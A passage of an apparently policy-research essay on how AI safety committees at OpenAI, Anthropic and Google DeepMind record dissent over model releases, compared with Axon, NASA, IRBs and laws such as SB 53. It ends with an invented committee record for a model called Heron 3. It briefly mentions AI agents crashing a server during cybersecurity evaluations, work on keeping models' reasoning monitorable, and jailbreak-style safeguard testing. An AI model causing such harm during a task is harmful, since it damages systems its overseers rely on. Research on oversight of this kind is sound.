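While OpenAI was investigating the attack, it was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it designated as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework contains no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI expected to add them before any model reached it.

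In August OpenAI slowed its training, announced new safeguards and promised to revise the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI described the original version as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra in early September. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them instead of applying standards written in advance. OpenAI could reply that it specified the safeguards for Astra when it announced them, as the framework requires.

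A committee member who agreed with the coalition could have recorded the specific objection that OpenAI had not yet made the update it had promised, but it is unknown whether any member did. The Ukrainian summary reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, so the release shows that the committee did not stop the model, but not whether it voted, set conditions or was unanimous. Christiano had no part in the decision as a member, because OpenAI announced his appointment the following week.

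Later in September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Otago Daily Times reported under the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, but management can also cancel one for safety reasons, with or without pressure from the committee, so the decision alone is not evidence that the committee acted.

The two Astra decisions had opposite results, but a short public record would be equally helpful for both. If OpenAI stated that the committee had cleared GPT-6 by three votes to one, or had ordered the cancellation of GPT-6.1, outsiders could begin to judge how independent the committee is. Neither statement would give attackers useful information.

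### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

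In their letter to the SSC and two other bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied acting outside their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during that work, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable so people can monitor it. They wrote that he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

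Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes, according to the letter. All three also denied leaking information to the press about model designs that are harder to monitor.

Each side has an interest in its own version of events, and both could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had not made clear. The letter does not accuse the committee of taking part in the dismissals. But the committee had good reason to ask what had happened, because it was overseeing the Hugging Face investigation, which Korbak and Balesni had both worked on.

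The researchers were mainly concerned about the effect on colleagues who remained. They wrote that if conduct that was normal one month could lead to dismissal the next, employees would have to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations and to circulate the letter internally.

If employees have become more cautious, the committee's records of dissent will be less complete, because members cannot object to problems that nobody reports. Three dismissed employees are not the best judges of how their former colleagues feel, and OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out. The committee could find out whether staff are holding back by interviewing safety employees without their managers present. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry used interviews to learn about the bank's intimidating atmosphere, which the minutes had not shown.

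No published rule requires the committee to answer the letter or mention it in its minutes. If a member raised the letter at a meeting and asked the secretary to attach it to the minutes, it would become part of the committee's records, which an attorney general could later demand.

### Reviews and outside assessors

OpenAI has begun to require more safety documents at earlier stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behavior) without structured safety documentation. OpenAI's eventual goal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

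In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* went further, requiring a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release. The first review could give a dissenter an earlier chance to object. In the Hugging Face case, the harm occurred during research, so an objection recorded only at release would have come too late. The first review would not have helped either, unless it had also covered the tests.

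The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would study its models and safeguards from within the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's inclusion eased one of the dismissed researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their firing as a pretext to stop working with METR. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

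Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and praised the four choices but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

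Assessors have no vote, but unlike a dissenting committee member, they do not depend on OpenAI's managers for their main job and can publish under their own names. A committee member could also cite an assessor's findings in a dissent, which would make the objection harder to dismiss as one person's unease. To influence a release decision, the findings would have to reach the committee before it decided, even if they were published later.

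### The annual mission report

Paragraph 17 of the California memorandum requires OpenAI's business to report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. In September, before the report had appeared, the coalition Not For Private Gain published a list of what it should contain. The coalition wanted to know when the committee had delayed models or required safeguards, how OpenAI had told the committee about security incidents, and what staff and money the committee had.

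The memorandum does not require the report to mention the committee, and the company that the committee oversees writes the report. A committee member who disputed the report's account of a release would have no right under the memorandum to have a reply published, unlike a director who resigns from a listed American company over a disagreement.

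## Oversight bodies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Axon

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that management wants. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other employee normally make the final decision, and the board and an outside trust hear about it afterwards. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, had an ethics board that could only advise, but its members' vote against a company plan became public within weeks.

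### Who approves a release at Anthropic

The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy that took effect in July and Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. It centers on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. Each report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks.

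Anthropic's experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that appoints most of the directors.

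Internal feedback is the closest thing to recorded dissent in Anthropic's policy. If an engineer comments that a ten-day test should have lasted a month, the directors and trustees should receive that comment. OpenAI makes no similar promise to tell its committee when management overrides the Safety Advisory Group.

But the feedback reaches the board and the Trust after the decision. Anthropic does not have to name the people who gave it, answer them or publish what they wrote. The policy contains no rules on votes, minutes or recorded dissent, whether by staff, directors or trustees. It also does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree.

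Risk Reports do not coincide with model releases. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it is required to forward internal feedback only for Risk Reports. If it starts using a riskier model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. A candid discussion might mention any staff objections, but the policy does not require this.

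### When the board and the Trust must agree

Anthropic may want to justify going ahead with a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. The company calls this marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an earlier version of the policy required approval even if the decision rested only partly on such an argument. Version 3.4 only requires Anthropic to explain the comparison with competitors when the argument plays a smaller part.

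The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, so the chief executive and the RSO will probably make that judgment first. If an employee points out in a written objection that the case for release fails without the comparison, the directors and trustees have grounds to insist on making that judgment themselves.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained regular briefings, the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and the power to approve the reviewers, according to the company's change log. A full external review is compulsory if a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that outsiders need to judge the risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves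 out too much, so an RSO who disagreed with the chief executive could trigger a review without winning a vote.

External reviewers must say whether they disagree with the report's key claims and why. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings, but does not ask its own directors for a public record of disagreement. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their objections may also arrive after a release. Anthropic wants to move toward completing external reviews before the board and the Trust review the report.

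The Trust can elect and remove its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares. Stokel-Walker reports that the Trust controls four of the seven board seats and the founders the other three. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen an explicit mandate to leave decisions on risky releases to the board. Trustees who disagreed with a release might have to persuade their directors to intervene, or replace them, while the model was already in use.

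A majority of seats also does not guarantee a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in October 2026, shortly before the listing, one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The chief executive could break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the Trust's three remaining appointees had opposed a release that the other three directors supported, Amodei could therefore have decided the matter. Minutes recording the three-to-three split would have been good evidence that the Trust's directors had objected, but the release would have gone ahead.

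Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members do have some protection from pressure. When Ben Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that they are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, whose rate-setting committee publishes the names of dissenters. Anthropic's policy has no such provision for the Trust.

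The trustees can address the public at least once a year, because the annual Public Benefit Report from Anthropic (2026) ends with their commentary. They could use it to object to a release, though perhaps months later. It is hard to judge how freely they could do so. In early October, loops noted that the agreement governing the Trust was not public. The same post reported that Anthropic must notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. For an ordinary Risk Report, the policy provides for notice only after approval.

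Trustees are not directors, so the disclosure rule on directors' resignations does not cover a trustee who resigns over a disagreement.

### How Anthropic's staff report breaches

Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose to send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to someone else, and the options must include an executive who is not the RSO's subordinate. If the complaint is about the RSO, the options must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document the report and its findings, and protect the employee from retaliation.

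The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those that investigators did not substantiate. It must hear promptly about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic may also tell the public, but does not have to.

An allegation of a breach therefore has a more secure route to the directors than a disagreement about judgment. Suppose the chief executive and the RSO read an engineer's objection to a ten-day test and approve the release anyway. They have followed the policy, so the engineer has no breach to report. Failing to send the engineer's feedback to the board would be a breach. Since February 2026 employees have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations, which may help someone who is unsure whether a breach has occurred.

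Roughly once a year, a third party must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It could verify that the internal feedback reached the board and the Trust, but its job does not include judging whether the feedback was right.

Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise does not necessarily allow employees to publish confidential test results or feedback.

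### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit evaluator that also works with OpenAI, access similar to its employees'. Six METR staff received Anthropic equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

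The following month METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's August report. The review says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic could therefore have removed an account of an internal disagreement, since such disagreements are not public, but METR could still have told readers that a redaction affected its conclusions.

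METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can therefore see where an outside reviewer was less confident than the company, though they had to wait until November 5, almost four months later. They cannot see where anyone on the board or the Trust was less confident.

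It is unclear whether METR's access extends to records of how Anthropic makes decisions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. That aim clearly covers test results and safeguards but may not cover board minutes. Employees of most companies cannot read board minutes, so access like an employee's would not automatically include them. METR's staff might still learn of a disagreement by working alongside the people involved.

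### Google DeepMind's councils

The *Frontier Safety Framework* of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and an alert requires a response plan.

The February 2025 version lists three bodies that might review and approve the plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It does not specify which of them will do so for a particular model. All three are internal, so a member who objects is usually opposing a plan that colleagues or superiors support.

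On paper, Google DeepMind's councils can block a release. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company may make it generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It is unclear from either version of the policy whether Google's senior management can overrule a council.

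The framework requires a written response plan and a written safety case but does not mention votes, minutes or dissenting opinions. If three council members found a safety case adequate and two did not, the company could comply with the framework without recording the other two members' objections. Under the February version, the company aims to inform governments when a model poses a serious risk that safeguards have not reduced, but a council that approved the safety case over objections would presumably not think the model posed such a risk.

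In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model, had reached an early warning level for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it released the model with additional safeguards. Outsiders could read the company's conclusion but could not tell whether all the reviewers had agreed with it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed, so the disclosure rule on resignations covers Alphabet's directors, but it does not cover council members.

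### Axon's vote on armed drones

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 with outside experts on technology, policing and civil liberties. The board could not bind the company, but in 2019 Axon agreed with its recommendation against putting facial recognition on police body cameras.

In the spring of 2022, Axon's ethics board considered a small pilot of Taser-armed drones, which police would have used only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted eight to four against the pilot. Members who later resigned wrote in their resignation statement that they had known Axon might proceed anyway, so they had also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had begun work on a public report about the proposal and their deliberations.

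On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The plan went far beyond the pilot that the ethics board had rejected, and the members had not had time to examine it. Before the announcement, they had urged the company to hold back. Afterwards they objected publicly, saying that they disagreed among themselves about police use of such drones but were all concerned about how Axon had handled the school plan.

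Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced on June 5 that the company was pausing the project. Nine of the twelve members signed the resignation statement, which is dated June 6. But in announcing the pause, Smith expressed regret that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he already knew about the resignations.

Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. That member was apparently willing to accept, or at least had not opposed, a limited trial by police, but objected to the company announcing something much larger without proper consultation.

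The table compares how the three companies' arrangements treat a disagreement about a product.

| Company | Who could act on it | Whether outsiders would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the RSO before approval. The board and the Trust usually hear afterwards, but must approve if marginal risk plays a major role. | Anthropic need not disclose disagreement among staff, directors or trustees. External reviewers can publish theirs. |
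| Google DeepMind | The council that reviews the safety case | The company need not disclose it. |
| Axon in 2022 | The company's management | Yes, because the members made it public. |

### Why Axon paused

The eight-to-four vote alone did not stop Axon, which knew the result for weeks and then announced a more ambitious plan. If the members had stayed silent, the vote would have remained advice that management had declined to follow.

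Axon paused the plan three days after announcing it. In those three days, the public and Axon's own advisers criticized it, and the company learned that most of the advisers were leaving. Smith attributed the pause to the need for more discussion with the people affected. The resignations and the publicity overlapped too closely for anyone to separate their effects, and each strengthened the other, since the resignations of the company's own ethics experts made the story more newsworthy. Public anger over armed drones in schools might have been enough by itself to cause the pause.

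The vote probably made the members' criticism harder to dismiss. They could show that they had studied a narrower version of the idea and rejected it before Uvalde, so Axon could not plausibly describe their objections as a hasty reaction to the news. The count also showed that four members had supported the pilot, which made the group look less like reflexive opponents of the company. The vote helped in these ways only because the members were free to publish the count.

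Pausing also cost Axon little, because it had only announced a concept and no customer was using the drones yet. The same pressure might achieve less at an AI company, which may lose revenue and customers to a competitor within days of withdrawing a finished model. Axon also did not promise to abandon the idea, and most of the people who had scrutinized the project had resigned by the time the pause began.

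Anthropic's trustees are in the most similar position to Axon's advisers, because they hold no equity and have careers elsewhere. Nine of Axon's twelve advisers resigned, which is much harder to dismiss than a single resignation. A Google DeepMind employee who lost a council vote and wanted to follow their example would risk a full-time job, and might have to break a duty of confidentiality just to reveal that there had been a vote.

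## What AI oversight bodies should have to record

Axon's advisers could publish their eight-to-four vote because they had counted it and were free to discuss it. No current AI law requires a safety committee to count or publish its votes. California, New York and the European Union expect frontier AI companies to document how they manage severe risks, but a company can follow all three sets of rules without recording that anyone disagreed.

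### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 gave New York's RAISE Act the same thresholds and much of the same wording (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has a chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

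| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | The European Commission could enforce the underlying Act from August 2026. |
| Governance records | A published framework that covers internal governance | The same | A report to the EU's AI Office on how the company decided to proceed, and a record of "key decisions" |
| Retention | Five years for anything the company redacts from published documents | The same | Ten years after release for technical documents, five years for incident records |
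| Government access | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | The full report by the time of release, and more on request |
| Staff reports | An anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation | None | No retaliation, as one sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Votes or dissent | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

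A company can satisfy the two American laws by describing its safety committee, without keeping any record of what the committee decides. Before releasing a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The summary could report a test score accurately but omit a committee member's opinion that the test was too short.

The EU code comes closer to requiring a record of dissent. It asks companies to describe how they decided to proceed, though "The committee reviewed the evaluations and approved the release" would probably be enough. It also expects them to keep track of key decisions so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the code. But it does not define a key decision, and a company can wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks, by which time people may remember a three-to-one vote as a consensus.

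Of the rules in these laws, SB 53's rules on staff reports come closest to a duty to respond. When an employee reports a danger anonymously, the company must send that person monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. These rules cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but an outside director on a safety committee is not normally an employee.

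The report must also concern a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who merely thinks a ten-day test should have lasted a month may not qualify.

New York considered stronger rules before amending its RAISE Act. The earlier version would have required companies to give state officials unredacted safety protocols and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law contains neither third-party audits nor whistleblower protections. But under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI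 Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, can consider additional reporting requirements. That office could probably ask companies to report committee votes without a new law.

Companies could also bind themselves to a rule on dissent by putting it in the frameworks they publish under these state laws. Both states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, so the state attorney general could enforce such a rule against Anthropic or OpenAI. The fines are trivial for companies of that size, but a public finding that one of them had buried a safety objection would be embarrassing. The risk of enforcement also gives companies a reason to leave the rule out.

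### Rules from research ethics, spaceflight and British boards

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) decide whether research on human subjects can go ahead. Under a federal regulation, 45 CFR 46.115, their minutes must show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. The minutes must also give the reasons for rejecting a study or requiring changes, and summarize any "controverted issues" and how the board resolved them.

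FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017) defines a controverted issue as one that causes a dispute among the members. Under the guidance, minutes do not have to name who cast each vote, but recording only that a motion "passed unanimously" is a breach. Review boards must keep the minutes for at least three years after the research ends, and federal inspectors can read and copy them.

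An institutional review board (IRB) must explain a rejection but not an ordinary approval. For a model release, a mistaken approval is usually the greater danger. The rule on recording disputes partly fills this gap. *Documenting discussions and decisions on research studies and activities*, from AAHRPP, which accredits research ethics programs, advises boards to summarize a dispute even if they accept the study exactly as submitted.

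NASA's procedure for formal dissent carries a disagreement up the management chain until someone with authority decides it. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement that someone considers important enough for "timely review and decision by higher-level management". Under NASA's rules for managing space programs, it works as follows:

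1. If time permits, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations.
2. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
3. Management puts its decision in writing, sends it to the dissenter and adds it to the program's records.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal, if necessary as far as the head of NASA.

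In urgent cases, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. Specialists called technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, guide dissents through the process. NASA funds them separately from the programs they check (NASA, 2023). Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have much less independence from management. NASA's procedure sets no deadline in days, so a reply could arrive after the decision has taken effect.

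Provision 8 of the UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to minute directors' unresolved concerns, even if they never reach a vote. A non-executive director who resigns with such concerns should also give the chair a written statement to circulate to the board. The code does not require anyone to reply, and it does not define when a concern is unresolved. Catherine Livingstone said that Commonwealth Bank's managers gave her assurances when she challenged them, so even under the UK code, a secretary might have considered the matter resolved and left her challenge out of the minutes.

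### Which decisions need a record

Others have asked for better records without proposing a rule on dissent. Schuett and colleagues list questions that an AI ethics board must settle, including which decisions to document, in what detail and for whom, but do not recommend answers. Not For Private Gain calls for disclosures about how OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers, but these would not reveal a member's objection to a release that the committee allowed. The recommendations that follow are original, except where an earlier source is cited.

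A committee could keep a detailed record of everything it discusses, but the important entries would be hard to find, and members might speak less freely, as the Federal Reserve's did after 1993. If it recorded only contested votes, the existence of a record would itself be a warning sign, and the majority would have a reason to talk a colleague out of objecting. It would be better to require a record for a short list of decisions, whether or not they are unanimous:

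- releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- resuming tests or training after a safeguard has failed;
- overriding the advice of an internal safety group;
- weakening a safety threshold or a required safeguard.

SB 53 already names release and extensive internal use as decisions that need a review of risk assessments. Resuming tests belongs on the list because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations three days after agents had crashed a server, apparently without a committee vote. When staff make one of the listed decisions, they should write the record and send it to the committee.

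Members should also be able to record an objection when there is no vote, as the British code allows. To keep out minor preferences, a committee could borrow the test in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of older training slides. The person objecting must have a sound rationale, consider the issue important enough for higher management to review, and specifically ask for a record. An objection such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not meet the test.

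### Names, reasons and evidence

IRBs have to record only the number of votes on each side, which gives members some protection from outsiders. In a four-member committee, however, everyone in the room knows who voted no. Leaving out the name hides it mainly from people who might help, such as a director or regulator who wants to question the dissenter. It also leaves the dissenter without proof where the law protects only directors whose dissent is on record. A committee of directors should therefore record names in its internal file, even if it publishes only the count.

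Recording dissent is harder in staff groups, because members depend on managers for their main jobs. Members could send their votes and reasons directly to the chair of the board's safety committee, who would pass on the reasons without the names. In a small group, managers might still guess who wrote them.

Members therefore also need protection against losing their seats. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove ethics board members for their substantive decisions. That protection should extend to reappointment. If management wants to replace a member who has dissented in the past year, it should have to give the safety committee its reasons in writing. Whistleblower law may not be enough. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, which describes the channels some US agencies provide for policy disagreements, notes that existing protections do not always cover such disagreements.

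A vote without reasons is hard for anyone else to use. A dissenter should identify the finding in dispute, cite the evidence and state what would change their vote. Stating that condition gives management something to accept or refuse, and lets others check later whether the worry was justified. The majority should give its reasons too, which would correct the imbalance in the IRB rule. Members who abstain should explain why, and the record should list members with a conflict of interest separately, as the FDA's guidance recommends.

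The record should also list the documents that members saw and when they received them. James Hardie's directors spent years in court over whether they had approved an announcement that two of them said they had never received.

NASA's joint statement of agreed facts is worth copying, because people who disagree about a decision often accept the same test results. But a majority could use the drafting to delay or weaken an objection. If the two sides cannot agree on a text by the end of the day, each should file its own version, which nobody else should be able to edit.

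### A duty to respond

Anyone who overrules a dissent should have to answer it in writing before the decision takes effect. NASA requires a written decision but sets no deadline, and SB 53 requires replies only to staff reports. The strongest reason to answer before a release is that the company can still change its mind. A company that answers a month later will mostly defend what it has already done.

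The obvious drawback is that one outvoted member could hold up a release. Capping the delay at two working days, however many members dissent, would limit this power. If the committee votes at least two working days before the planned release, the rule would not delay it. In an emergency, such as an urgent security fix, management could answer orally and put the answer in writing within 24 hours, following NASA's exception for urgent cases.

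Management should write the answer when the member's condition concerns tests or safeguards, because it controls them. Management should accept the condition, accept part of it or reject it, and give reasons and evidence for whatever it rejects. "Management has considered the member's concerns" should not count as an answer. The member cannot veto the release, which can go ahead once the answer arrives unless the committee or the full board stops it.

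### Who else should see it

If a dissent stays within the committee, only the people who have already rejected it know about it. NASA notifies managers two levels above the original decision. A company's full board should receive every contested record, along with management's answer, before the release.

One reason to tell a government body about dissents is that the board may share the majority's financial interests. OpenAI's agreement with California lets the company keep a split vote from the attorney general. But officials may lack the expertise to judge a technical dispute, and members may soften their objections if they expect the state to read them. A reasonable compromise would be to send officials the full record on the day of release if the dissenter believes the release breaks the law or creates a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Officials could receive a quarterly list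 of other dissents.

Lawmakers would need to protect the confidentiality of these records. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and staff reports from California's public records law. A committee's record of dissent is not on that list, so a company would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets.

### Drafts, retention and legal advice

Dissenters should write their own entries and submit them on the day of the vote. The secretary can draft the rest of the minutes and circulate them within one working day. Committees usually approve minutes at the next meeting, which gives everyone more time to check them but may leave an error uncorrected until after the release. If members disagree about the draft, the secretary should attach a dated correction and keep the original text.

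A weakness in a model may come to light years after its release, when the people who approved it have left. The earlier RAISE text would have made companies keep their audit reports for as long as they used the model plus five years. Committee records should follow the same rule, with the EU code's ten years after release as a minimum. A company that released a model in 2027 and retired it in 2029 would then keep the record until 2037. IRBs, by comparison, could discard their records three years after a study ended. Keeping records longer does leave more old documents that can leak or turn up in a lawsuit.

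Legal privilege can keep a record from everyone who might act on it. Companies need confidential legal advice, because directors who fear disclosure may not ask whether a release is legal. But if the minutes mix legal advice with test results, the company's lawyers may try to withhold the entire document. In most American courts, a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator also loses the privilege against everyone else. A statute exempts banks from this rule, but it generally doesn't cover AI companies.

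The committee should keep legal advice in a separate annex and note only its subject and date in the main record. A member can still write that a release would break a particular rule, without repeating the lawyers' advice.

### When to publish

A company that never publishes dissents protects candor and security, but the public hears only the collective view. Publishing the full reasons immediately would put the most pressure on the company, as it did in China, but it could also help attackers. At a listed company, it might move the share price, which would give colleagues another reason to pressure the dissenter.

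The company could instead publish the vote count on the day of the release and state whether it met the dissenter's condition. The reasons could follow within a year, naming directors but not staff. SB 53's rule on redactions would suit these documents. The company would describe what kind of information it had removed and why, and keep the original. A year should usually be long enough to fix a weakness and short enough for the dispute to remain relevant. However, no study supports that exact period, and none supported the Federal Reserve's five years.

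### A model record

The following record applies these rules to an invented case. A committee with the power to block releases is considering Heron 3, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers have spent ten days trying to make it attack software it should refuse to attack.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Meeting | Safety committee of the board, Monday, March 1, 2027, 10 a.m. |
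| Decision | Clear Heron 3 for release to business customers on March 4 |
| Present | Chen (chair), Lindqvist, Okafor and Rivera. No conflicts of interest. |
| Documents | Capability report and safeguards report, received February 25. Note on the retest, received March 1 at 8 a.m. |
| Agreed facts | Testers succeeded in 12 of 1,200 attempts (1.0%). The company's limit is 2%. Nine of the 12 successes came in the last two days, from 240 attempts (3.75%). Engineers blocked the method behind those nine. Testers then tried it 240 more times and succeeded twice (0.8%). |
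| Point in dispute | Whether the ten-day average or the last two days better predicts how the safeguards will perform after release |
| Vote | For: Chen, Lindqvist, Okafor. Against: Rivera. Abstaining: none. |
| Majority's reasons | The average is within the limit, and engineers have dealt with the method that caused the late successes. |
| Dissent, in Rivera's words | The testers were still getting better at breaking the safeguards when the test ended. The retest covered one known method and tells us little about the next one. This model could carry out attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage. |
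| Rivera's condition | I would vote yes after 14 more days of testing by an outside team, if fewer than 2% of attempts succeed in each week. |
| Management's answer, March 2 | Accepted in part. An outside team will run the 14-day test from March 4. Until the committee has reviewed the results, only 200 customers whose identity we have verified will have access. We reject a full delay because these customers need the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If 2% or more of attempts succeed in either week, we will suspend access within 24 hours. |
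| Deadlines | March 2: secretary circulates the draft. March 3, noon: members send corrections. March 3, 5 p.m.: last time for management's answer. March 17: outside test ends. March 19: committee receives the results. March 22: committee votes on wider release. |
| Recipients | March 3: full board, chief executive and head of the internal safety group. March 4: outside testers and California's attorney general. |
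| Publication | March 4: vote count, and a statement that management accepted part of the condition. By March 4, 2028: reasons, with any redactions explained. |
| Retention | Five years after the company stops using Heron 3, and at least until March 4, 2037 |

Both sides have a reasonable case. Even if the true success rate were exactly 2%, testers would get nine or more successes in 240 attempts about 5% of the time, so the last two days could have been bad luck. Rivera's condition would test this much better, because the outside team would make 840 attempts a week at the same pace. A true rate of 3.75% would produce about 31 successes, while the condition allows at most 16.

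Rivera lost the vote, but the company restricted the release and agreed to a rule for suspending it. Managers at a real company might have refused to change anything. The directors would then have had the figures, the objection and the refusal the day before the release, while they could still stop it.

Under SB 53 alone, the company could have published the 1.0% average without mentioning the last two days. The record would make it riskier to claim that the safeguards had stayed within the limit throughout the test. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, and executives who had read the agreed facts would struggle to use that exception.

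### Objections

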